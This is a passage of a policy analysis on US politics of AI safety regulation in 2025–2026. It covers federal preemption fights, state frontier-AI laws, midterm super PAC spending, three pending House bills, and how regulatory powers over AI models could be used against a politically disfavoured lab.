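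The industry tried again in December 2025, through the annual defence bill. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, led the effort with support from Republican congressional leaders, and Meta, OpenAI, Google and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz all favoured a federal standard, according to Insurance Journal. Members of the defence committees in both chambers resisted. The House majority leader, Steve Scalise, conceded that the defence bill "wasn't the best place" for the standard, and the Senate leader, John Thune, said both sides were "kind of dug in".

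Trump then acted alone. His order of 11 December directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome ones, and it threatened to withhold some broadband money from states that kept them. A president cannot override a state law by order, so the order made state laws harder to keep but did not remove them. It also directed officials to draft a federal law that would override state rules, with exceptions that included child safety.

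In both 2025 attempts, the industry offered states and safety advocates little in exchange. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, offered a trade instead. According to LawAI, a legal research institute, he spent months looking for a Democrat to support a bill that would override state laws, and persuaded Lori Trahan of Massachusetts. Trahan wrote that Anthropic's announcement of Mythos and its hacking abilities had motivated her.

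Their draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, appeared on 4 June 2026 and ran to 269 pages. It combined safety requirements for the largest developers with a three-year override of state laws on AI development, and two more members from each party joined them in releasing it (Roll Call (2026)). The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours (DLA Piper (2026)), objecting to the override. The White House had been sceptical of any strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

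Voters would probably accept giving up state AI rules for federal ones. Half of AIPI's respondents, including 47% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats, wanted states to regulate AI until Congress passes its own law, though this does not show how strong the federal rules would have to be. In September, Senate negotiators were discussing a similar bargain. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that their draft would override state laws but also give AI companies a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps against harm, and let the government block unsafe models.

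Some supporters of a federal AI law will accept one only if it overrides state laws. *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono, 2026), an October response to a framework from Democratic Senator Maria Cantwell, argues that a federal statute would help consumers and industry only if it replaced the states' rules. Londono writes for the Cato Institute, which had defended Anthropic's free speech in court. A group can defend a safety-focused lab against the government and still oppose the state laws that the lab's admirers want.

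### Democratic states' laws and Republican states' bills

California, New York and Illinois, all governed by Democrats, have enacted laws on the most advanced AI models. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes these laws, which cover transparency, safety plans and incident reports.

California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and it bars them from punishing employees who raise safety concerns. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is similar but requires incident reports within 72 hours. Illinois legislators passed their bill shortly before the Obernolte–Trahan draft appeared, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

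These laws mostly require companies to disclose what they are doing and keep their own promises. They don't set a standard that models must meet. Partly for that reason, the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that usually favours light regulation, calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" for such a fast-changing technology. Conservative opinion is therefore less hostile to the Democratic states' approach than the White House's orders suggest.

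Republican legislators have proposed similar rules. Doug Fiefia, a Republican in the Utah House, introduced a bill in 2026 to make the largest developers publish plans for public safety and child protection. The White House opposed the bill, and Utah has no such law. Ron DeSantis's AI bill of rights also failed in Florida. Texas passed an AI law in 2025 that forbids systems designed for certain harmful purposes, such as encouraging self-harm, but it does not require safety plans from the companies that train the most advanced models.

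A Democratic governor loses little by defying Trump and may gain votes, while a Republican legislator who does so risks a primary challenge and damage to the state's relations with Washington. White House pressure therefore works mainly on Republican states, and can split state laws along party lines even where voters are not divided by party. Utah's and Florida's bills might have failed anyway, since most bills do. But on this evidence, Trump's opposition has done more than Republican voters' opinions to keep AI safety laws out of Republican states.

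The state laws also affect bargaining in Congress. A lab cannot easily run one safety programme for Californians and another for everyone else, so California's rules influence the whole country. This makes federal preemption more valuable to companies and having no federal law more tolerable for Democrats. A Democrat who rejects a weak federal bill keeps SB 53, which she might lose if the bill passed with an override of state law.

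### Money in the midterms

Legislators also listen to donors, and AI companies spent heavily on the 2026 elections, mostly through super PACs. These groups can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. The largest, Leading the Future, raised about $125 million in 2025. Its main backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Meta set aside about $65 million for state races. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) reports that the spending was meant to block state AI rules and punish the legislators who promoted them.

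Leading the Future named Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who sponsored the RAISE Act, as its first target when he ran for Congress. Spending against a candidate can deter other legislators regardless of who wins the race. A state senator with a minor interest in AI may decide that a safety bill isn't worth facing millions of dollars in hostile advertising.

In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Former members of Congress Chris Stewart, a Republican, and Brad Carson, a Democrat, founded the group. Carson also runs Americans for Responsible Innovation. These ties affect how much weight to give some evidence about the Pentagon dispute, because Stewart signed the March letter defending Anthropic, and Americans for Responsible Innovation paid for polls on military AI that month. Those polls may still be accurate,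 but their sponsor is not clearly independent of the dispute.

Both networks created separate arms for Republicans and Democrats, which suggests that neither wanted AI to become a party issue. The industry needs Republican allies now and Democratic ones from January, and supporters of safety rules need 60 senators. However, Anthropic's money could hurt its cause. Sacks had already accused the company of frightening people to get regulations that suit it. Republicans who hear that a safety bill is the project of a company at odds with the president have another reason to distrust the bill.

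Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that most of the Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost in November, as did the groups' largest general election bet, in South Carolina. Public First called the result "a crushing blow". *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) attributes the Democratic victories partly to anger over data centres. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the industry's groups had already changed tactics by late October because of a backlash in both parties.

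Republicans in close races lost almost everywhere, so these losses do not show that voters punished the industry. Public First also had a strong incentive to exaggerate its rivals' defeat. The groups' change of tactics before the election is better evidence, because they had their own polling, had money at stake, and would not have changed a message that was working.

Legislators who feared the AI industry's money in 2025 now know that $125 million did not produce a friendly Congress. They are likely to fear it less in 2027, even if the money had little to do with the election results.

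### Three bills and their sponsors

By early December 2026, Congress had dozens of AI bills, according to Bullis (2026), *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*. Three serious bills dealt with the most advanced models. The oldest of the three, the FRONTIER Act, began as a slimmer version of the Obernolte–Trahan draft. Obernolte introduced it in July with Trahan among its five original cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

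The July version placed heavier duties on larger companies. It required any developer that trained a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to publish information about the model and report incidents. Companies with at least $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years also had to publish a safety plan and pay for an independent audit every year. The bill targeted "catastrophic risk", which its text, published by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), defines partly by size, as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

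That version still overrode some state laws, though fewer than the June draft. Democratic cosponsor Scott Peters supported it partly because it set uniform standards "instead of a fifty-state" patchwork, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

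After the election, Trahan revised the bill, and two others appeared. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models, let the government block dangerous ones, and leave stronger state laws in force.

| | FRONTIER Act, revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
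| Lead sponsors | Lori Trahan (D) | Adam Schiff (D) | Don Beyer (D), Sara Jacobs (D), Celeste Maloy (R) |
| Who checks the models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Condition for release | No binding federal safety standard | Government approval | Government safety standards, which the commerce secretary can enforce by blocking release |

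In September, Schiff argued that Congress should require every company to accept independent monitors who could evaluate and report risks, and that Congress had already failed by letting social media companies regulate themselves (Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*). He introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. The bill amounts to a licensing system. Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect formalise the voluntary reviews the Trump administration already conducts.

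The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, is the strictest. It would make developers liable when their models do unintended harm to others. The Commerce Department's testing centre could also require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to maintain human oversight of AI research, which could amount to a ban on fully automated AI development. Most of this would take effect only after 18 months, a long time at the current pace of progress, but the emergency power to halt a model would take effect almost immediately. An official could also use that power to hurt a particular company, so both parties have reason to be cautious.

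Obernolte had not joined the revised FRONTIER Act by 4 December, though Trahan was still talking to him. His name came off the bill after the override of state laws was removed, most likely because his support had depended on that override. After their victory in November, Democrats had less reason to accept it. This partly fits the sorting argument, since a party that expects to win can hold out for more. But Obernolte and Trahan disagreed about states' powers, while both supported audits and incident reports.

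The strictest bill is also the only one with a Republican sponsor, contrary to what the sorting argument predicts. That sponsor, Maloy, represents Utah, where the White House had opposed a Republican bill. She praised the new bill for leaving room for "Utah and other states to set safeguards of their own", and Jacobs called it "a floor – not a ceiling" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). A bill that lets states set their own safeguards may lose Republicans who want one national market and gain a few who care about states' rights.

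Only one House Republican has offered support, and Democrats will not need her vote after January. In the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes, Democrats will hold 56 seats from January and will need four Republican votes. Neither Schiff's bill nor Trahan's has a Republican sponsor. All three bills expire when this Congress ends on 3 January. The first test of Republican support will be who cosponsors the bills when they are reintroduced.

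### The Kids Online Safety Act

Support from both parties does not guarantee that a bill becomes law. Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, first introduced the Kids Online Safety Act in 2022. It would have required social media companies to take reasonable care to protect minors from harms such as eating disorders and sexual exploitation. Parents whose children had died campaigned for it. In July 2024 the Senate passed it 91 to 3, with a children's privacy bill attached, but it did not become law.

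Some Republicans, including Speaker Mike Johnson, feared that regulators would use the Kids Online Safety Act to censor conservative views, while some progressives feared that Republican officials would use it to hide material about gay and transgender people. Large technology companies lobbied against it. A House committee approved an altered version in September 2024, but House leaders never scheduled a floor vote, and the bill expired that winter.

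Party sorting explains little of this. The bill's opponents differed in their politics and needed only to persuade the people who control the House schedule. So if an AI safety bill fails in 2027, that alone will not show that sorting blocked it. A vote on party lines would be evidence of sorting. If leaders never schedule a vote on a bill with many sponsors from both parties, lobbying or the leaders' own objections would be a better explanation.

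The act also shows that a long list of sponsors does little to predict whether a bill will pass. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that, in September 2026, Republican Senator John Kennedy was preparing a bill to require an AI kill switch, Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence and Josh Hawley had a safety bill, but senators expected none of them to move. In the House, Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran had proposed a kill switch in July. Lieu's office cited AIPI's finding that 86% of voters want one, which came from the question that gave no argument against a kill switch. Even if true support were 70%, that would not get the bill onto the floor.

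### Three ways the parties could settle the issue

If Democrats become the party of AI safety, the House will probably pass strict bills in 2027 and Senate Republicans or Trump will stop them. New rules would then come from Democratic-led states and, whenever a Democrat is president, from executive orders. Neither would be secure, because a later Congress could override the state laws and a Republican president could revoke the orders, as Trump did with Biden's AI order within a day of taking office. Democrats might enact a strict federal law after 2028 if they won the presidency and weakened the Senate's 60-vote rule, but Republicans could repeal it in the same way. Early signs of this partisan split would be party-line votes on amendments, Maloy withdrawing from her bill, and Republican voters' support for safety tests falling from 72% towards half.

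Populists in both parties could instead unite against the companies. Sanders and Hawley disagree about most things, but both think AI companies have too much power. A coalition like theirs would agree more on whom to blame than on how to test a model, so it would favour rights to sue, limits on data centres, job protections and prohibitions that voters can easily understand. Some of these measures would reduce serious risks, but others would be hard to apply. For example, a guaranteed off switch would do little to control a model that anyone can download and run on their own computer.

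Such a coalition is likeliest to win first on child safety, because the issue also attracts less populist members. The SAFE KIDS Act, a companion chatbot bill from Schiff and John Curtis, a Utah Republican, would set rules on transparency and children's data (Office of Sen. John Curtis (2026)). Trump's own order on state laws made an exception for child safety, so vetoing such a bill would be awkward for him. Populists would also need to get around reluctant party leaders. In the House, they could use a discharge petition, which forces a vote if 218 members sign it, as happened in November 2025 with the bill to release the government's files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Republican signatures on a petition for an AI bill would be the clearest sign of this outcome.

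Party leaders could also agree on an AI bill with little publicity. The political scientist Frances Lee found in *Beyond Ideology* (2009) that senators divide more sharply by party on an issue when the president has made it part of his agenda, even if the issue has little to do with ideology. An AI bill might therefore be most likely to pass if Trump never mentions it. Leaders would add its text at a late stage to a defence or spending bill that Congress has to pass, as happened with the Senate's rules on military AI. It would probably require incident reports and outside audits, permanently fund the Commerce Department's testing centre and place some limit on state laws. These rules would be weaker than those in the SAFE AI Act but harder to repeal, because leaders of both parties would have agreed to them.

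Scott Bessent and Susie Wiles, who favour some oversight, could negotiate such a deal for the administration. AI companies would probably accept it if it replaced state laws, but many Democrats would not, and they have more power to refuse after November. The best early sign of a deal would be Obernolte's return to the FRONTIER Act, because he and Trahan would first have to agree on which state laws the bill would override.

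## Safety powers that a government can use against its opponents

The three leading bills on advanced AI would all let the Commerce Department block a dangerous model. An official with that power could also block a model because its maker had annoyed the president, and call the decision a safety measure.

A safety regulator needs discretion to decide cases that no rule settles in advance, partly because the effects of a technology are often hard to foresee until it is too late to manage them easily. Amodei (2026) mentions this problem, which scholars call the Collingridge dilemma, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. But the more discretion officials have, the more easily they can punish a critic. Removing discretion from a law protects labs from retaliation but leaves the public exposed to dangers that legislators did not foresee. Amodei wants the government to be able to block models, but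 with protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". His company was suing the administration at the time, so it had its own reasons to ask for that protection.

Retaliation can also make AI less safe. *Concerning macrostrategic implications of Fable 5 export*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the June export controls slowed Anthropic, the most safety-focused lab, while its rivals carried on. The argument holds only if Anthropic is more careful than its rivals.

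### Which party trusts the government to regulate AI

In February 2026, Pew Research Center asked 5,119 adults how confident they were that the government would regulate AI effectively. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) compares their answers with those from 2024, when Pew last asked the question and Joe Biden was president.

| Little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI | 2024 | 2026 | Change |
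|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 54% | 74% | +20 |
| Republicans | 70% | 61% | −9 |
| All adults | 62% | 67% | +5 |

Republicans were 16 points more sceptical than Democrats under Biden, and Democrats were 13 points more sceptical than Republicans under Trump. A simple calculation separates the effect of the presidency from the general rise in doubt. Suppose that doubt rose by *c* points in both parties, and that having the other party's president adds *p* points. Democrats gained an opposing president and Republicans lost one, so

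$$c + p = 20 \qquad c - p = -9$$

which gives *c* = 5.5 and *p* = 14.5. Without the 14.5 points, the parties would have been within 2 points of each other in both years. On this estimate, Democrats and Republicans hardly differ in how far they trust the government to regulate AI, except that each trusts it less when the other side runs it.

If so, Republicans should become the more sceptical party again under a Democratic president. But two surveys cannot show that the effect is equally strong in both parties, and some Democrats may have lost confidence because of what Trump did on AI rather than because he is a Republican. Democrats' answers in 2027 will help test this, because their party will control Congress while Trump is still president. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes lawmakers' promises to investigate AI companies, data centres and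 the industry's ties to the White House. These investigations are also discretionary, since a committee chair can subpoena a company without first showing that it did anything wrong.

Distrust of Trump's government has not stopped Democrats from wanting more regulation. At about the same time as Pew's survey, Annenberg found that 77% of them thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. If both surveys are right, at least 51% of Democrats (74 + 77 − 100) held both views. The views are compatible because Pew asked about effectiveness. Democrats could lack confidence because they expected Trump's officials to regulate too weakly, which is a reason to want a stronger law, or because they expected them to abuse their powers, which is a reason to want a narrower one.

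Polls on particular rules rarely mention the risk of abuse. In AIPI's June survey, 70% of Democrats preferred compulsory government review of models to voluntary review, but the question did not mention that Trump's appointees would run it. Harris voters' support for data centres fell by 21 points when a question mentioned Trump and AI, so support for compulsory review might also fall if opponents campaigned on who would be in charge, though nobody seems to have tested this.

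### A dangerous discovery at a disfavoured lab

Suppose a lab's chief executive has campaigned against the president. The lab tests its next model, finds that it can plan attacks on the control systems of water plants, and reports this to the government. A rival on good terms with the president has an equally capable model but has not tested it for this ability. What the government can do to the lab depends on which kind of safety law Congress has passed.

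| Design | What hostile officials could do to the lab | What the public loses if the law removes their discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before each release | Delay the decision or demand more tests | Nobody can hold back a model whose danger the written tests miss |
| Licence for the company | Suspend all its work over one model | A company that keeps hiding problems can go on building |
| Export controls | Restrict the model at once by private letter | Foreign spies may keep their access while officials write a rule |
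| Published capability thresholds | Little, unless they can move the threshold | Dangerous models just below the threshold escape |
| Transparency duties | Cite the lab's report to justify using another power | Officials cannot ask about a danger missing from the required list |
| Liability through the courts | Sue this lab and ignore its rival | Government lawyers cannot pursue the worst offender first |
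| Independent board | Press the members or replace them | Members may fail to agree in an emergency |
| Ban on retaliation | Act anyway and give safety as the reason | Officials may hesitate to restrain a lab that has criticised them |

**Approval and licences.** Under an approval system, the easiest way to punish a lab is to delay. Officials who refuse approval must give a reason that the lab can challenge in court, but they need hardly any reason to ask for another round of tests. Licences give officials lasting leverage because companies must renew them. In 1972 Richard Nixon, angry at the Washington Post's reporting on Watergate, predicted on tape that its owner would have trouble renewing its television licences. Challengers with ties to Nixon soon contested the licences of its Florida stations. The company kept them, but its publisher, Katharine Graham, later wrote that the defence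 had cost more than $1 million.

A deadline would limit delay by letting the lab release the model if the regulator did not decide within, for example, 60 days. But a model too complicated to assess in that time would then reach the public without a full assessment. OpenAI would give the outside evaluator no power to block a release, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). Officials could not use such an evaluator to block the disfavoured lab's model, but the evaluator could not block the rival's model either.

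Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) describes a compromise in which a government agency could act only if a lab had not published its required reports, if the outside evaluator was unqualified or had too little time or access, or if the lab or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. The agency could not act on its own view of the risk, might have to ask a court to impose the penalty, and would have to hold equally capable models to the same standard. In the example, the rival would also have to hire an evaluator, who would probably find the same ability, so officials could not easily restrict one model and ignore the other.

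This arrangement moves some of the discretion to whoever chooses the evaluators. Anthropic suggests that the government might license and rate them, and an administration could license only those it expected to be hard on its critics. Anthropic also suggests assigning evaluators at random, but that helps only if the list of licensed evaluators is fair. The public also loses some protection, because if an intelligence agency learned of a danger that the evaluator had missed, the regulator could not act on that knowledge alone.

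Emergencies are harder, because officials may have to act before any court can hear the case. A House bill from July would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs says the SAFE AI Act's emergency power covers models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". Much depends on who decides what is serious and immediate. One safeguard in Anthropic's framework would reverse an emergency order after a set period unless a court upholds it, which would limit the damage from a dishonest order without preventing it.

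Export controls leave officials the most discretion of any of these powers. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that the Commerce Department can send a company a letter that requires a licence immediately, without the public notice and comment that precede most new rules. Commerce had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China before it restricted Anthropic's models in June. Speed matters when a foreign government may be getting dangerous help from a model. But Commerce could act just as fast under a published standard, and it would then have to explain why one model met the standard and another did not.

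Even some opponents of licensing prefer it to letters like these. Out of Control's *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?* argues against requiring AI companies to get approval for their models, as drug makers must for medicines. But it calls unexplained export controls "far worse", because companies that don't know when officials will step in will be slow to release new tools.

A numerical threshold in a statute leaves officials little to decide. The July FRONTIER Act, for example, sets a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations, and the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says the count includes substantial later modifications. A company's politics cannot change its total. But the number of operations is only a rough guide to danger. Anthropic proposes a threshold ten times lower, applied only to companies with large AI revenue or research spending. It also thinks dangerous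 models may come to need less training, so it suggests adding thresholds based on what models can do. Those would track danger better, but someone would have to judge whether a model had crossed one, which would bring back some discretion.

**Transparency.** A duty to disclose can hurt the lab in the example, even though it gives officials no power to stop a release and so seems the safest design for a lab with political enemies. The lab's report would give officials a reason to use some other power against it, while the rival that ran no tests has nothing to report. The lab might therefore prefer not to disclose what it found.

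California caps the penalty for a violation of its law at $1 million. If the state detects half of all failures to report, hiding the discovery costs the lab at most $500,000 on average. Suppose reporting it brings a 1% chance that federal officials take a product off the market, at a cost of $1 billion. The average cost of honesty is then

$$0.01 \times \$1{,}000{,}000{,}000 = \$10{,}000{,}000$$

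or 20 times the cost of hiding. Anthropic would have penalties grow with a company's worldwide revenue. For a lab with $10 billion in revenue, a fine of 1% would be $100 million. With the same even chance of detection, hiding would cost $50 million on average, and reporting would be the cheaper choice. A small fixed fine may therefore fail precisely when labs fear retaliation.

**Liability.** A court has to approve any damages, which protects a lab from an official who wants to ruin it quickly. Government lawyers still choose whom to sue. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) reports that Florida was trying to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. A judge would have to agree, whatever Florida's motives. Liability's main weakness is that damages come after the harm, and a company cannot pay more than it owns. A lab worth $380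 billion would bear at most 38% of the cost of a trillion-dollar disaster, so the threat of a lawsuit would give it too little reason for caution.

### Independent boards after *Trump v. Slaughter*

An independent review board was the most popular choice in ITIF's poll on who should make decisions about AI. Congress used to protect such boards by allowing the president to dismiss members only for cause, usually inefficiency, neglect of duty or misconduct. In March 2025, Trump fired the two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, because their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, and Slaughter sued.

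On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that protecting FTC commissioners from being fired without cause violated the constitutional separation of powers. The ruling overturned *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had allowed this protection. The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, so anyone who exercises it on his behalf must answer to him. The justices did not fully define executive power, but they held that it includes making binding rules, deciding cases inside an agency and suing companies on the government's behalf. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can now probably fire the members of dozens of commissions at will. He could almost certainly do the same to the members of a board with the power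 to license or block AI models.

An exception for the Federal Reserve, the central bank, is unlikely to help an AI board. The same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court voted 5–4 to reject the government's request to let Trump remove one of the bank's governors while her lawsuit continued, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). The justices relied on the bank's distinct history, which an AI board would lack. The dissenters in *Slaughter* warned that that ruling exposed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, probably the closest existing model for a regulator of dangerous technology.

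The ruling makes responsibility clearer, because if a president controls the regulator, voters know whom to blame when it treats a lab unfairly. But evidence from the Anthropic dispute suggests few of them would change their votes over such treatment.

Congress can still make a board harder to misuse. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a minimum number of members to be present, or more than a simple majority to act. Suppose an AI board has five seats, three of them for the president's party, and needs four votes to block a model. The president's party would then need a vote from the other party to block the disfavoured lab's model. But the president could dismiss the two opposition members, as Trump did at the FTC. With only three votes, the remaining members could not punish the lab, but they also could not block a dangerous model from any other company. If the law instead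 required four-fifths of the sitting members, the three could block any model by voting together.

A board that only tested models and published the results might keep its protection from removal, because the justices accepted that not every office Congress creates carries executive power. No court has ruled on such a board for AI, and the board would depend on other officials to act on its findings. The three leading bills would put the regulator in the Commerce Department, whose secretary the president could always dismiss, so *Slaughter* does little to weaken them. But it leaves their sponsors with less to offer legislators who want a more independent regulator.

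### A ban on retaliation

Congress could forbid officials to use an AI safety law against a company because of its speech, its refusals or its political ties. Liccardo's failed amendment in March would have done something similar for companies that refused to deploy risky technology. The motive would be hard to prove, though. In the example, officials could cite the lab's own report of a dangerous ability, and a judge might well believe them.

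A strong ban on retaliation would also help labs that deserved restrictions. A company that expected trouble could criticise the president loudly and then call any enforcement retaliation. Some officials would hesitate to act, and others would spend months in court over a model that really was dangerous. The ban would work better if officials had to publish their reasons and explain how they had treated other models with the same abilities. If they had not tested a rival's comparable model, they would have to say why, and the lab could win its case without proving their motives.

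The Cato Institute criticises the June export controls partly because Anthropic, not the government, made the order public. Publishing the reasons for an order can also be risky, because a detailed account of a model's weakness could help someone exploit it. A judge could review the sensitive parts in private, but the public would then have to trust the judge.

### Officials already have powers like these

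Officials can punish an AI lab without a safety law. EFF, which supported Anthropic in court, points out that the Trump administration has reduced AI regulation overall while repeatedly singling out one company. The administration used existing supply-chain and export laws to do so. Duffy notes that one of the supply-chain laws gives the targeted company no notice, no chance to respond and very limited court review. A new law that required published standards and a hearing would give labs more protection. For the same reason, Rozenshtein wants Congress to set standards and a process.

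This argument is convincing about emergency powers but less so about routine ones. According to Lawfare, the only publicly known use of either supply-chain law before the action against Anthropic was a 2025 order against Acronis, a Swiss cybersecurity firm. Using them against an American lab was unusual, and it attracted attention and lawsuits. Under an approval system, officials would have to make a decision on every major release by every large lab. They could use each decision to do a small favour or cause a small delay, and few of these decisions would make the news.

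New safeguards would also do little if the old powers stayed as they were, because an official who found the new procedure too demanding could send an export letter instead. To prevent that, Congress would have to make the safety law the only way to restrict a domestic model on safety grounds, and define narrowly when export controls could still apply. National-security officials would probably resist, and their objection would be reasonable if a foreign government had stolen a model or was using it to plan attacks.

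Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking* is more pessimistic, arguing that what the law says did not matter for Anthropic because the administration treated the company as a political enemy. If that were entirely true, a new safety law would add no danger and its safeguards would add no protection. But Anthropic did win its case in California, though it took almost six months. Safeguards would therefore do more good if they applied before a penalty took effect, for example by requiring a court order first.

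The timing of a new law could also make its powers easier to accept. If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act in the middle of 2027, most of its measures would take effect 18 months later, around January 2029, when the next president takes office. Neither party knows who that will be, so legislators in both have a reason to write limits they could accept if an opponent won. The act's emergency power has no such delay, so Trump's officials would be the first to hold it.
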